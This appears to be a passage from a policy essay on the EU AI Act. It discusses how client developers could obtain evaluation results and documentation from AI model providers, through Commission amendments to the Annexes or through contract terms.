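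There is little evidence that documentation changes what developers do, and this is the weakest part of the case for a mandate. That is a good reason to start with information that is easy to disclose. Providers of models with systemic risk already have to record their evaluation results and metrics for the AI Office. They could give clients a version without the details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and add a few sentences on why they chose the metrics. The Commission could require this without a new law, since Article 53 empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops. It would have to show that the change reflects such developments, and models that now work through long tasks with tools are a plausible example.

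### Asking for it in a contract

If the law doesn't entitle a client developer to the information, she can try to get it by contract. A contract can cover what her product needs, such as test results for replies that quote abuse or 60 days' notice before the model changes. The provider may also be more willing to share a sensitive result with a client who has promised to keep it private than to publish it.

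This mostly helps clients with bargaining power. A hospital group that spends millions on software can insist on seeing test results before it signs. A developer who pays $50 a month usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, which often disclaim any promise about output quality. She could ask an industry association to negotiate for its members, or choose a provider with better standard terms. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms for contracts between suppliers and companies that build high-risk systems, and other clients could adapt those terms.

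When clients get test results through private agreements, each has to negotiate separately for the same information, and confidentiality clauses may stop them from comparing what they learned. A client still choosing between two providers may not get results from either until close to signing.

She can make the more modest request that the provider's published documentation become part of the contract. A provider can promise that it ran the test it describes, on the data it describes, and got the results it reports. It can't sensibly promise that a classifier will judge every comment correctly, or that the error rate on her site will match the one on the test set. If the documentation misreported the test, she could hold the provider responsible under the contract.
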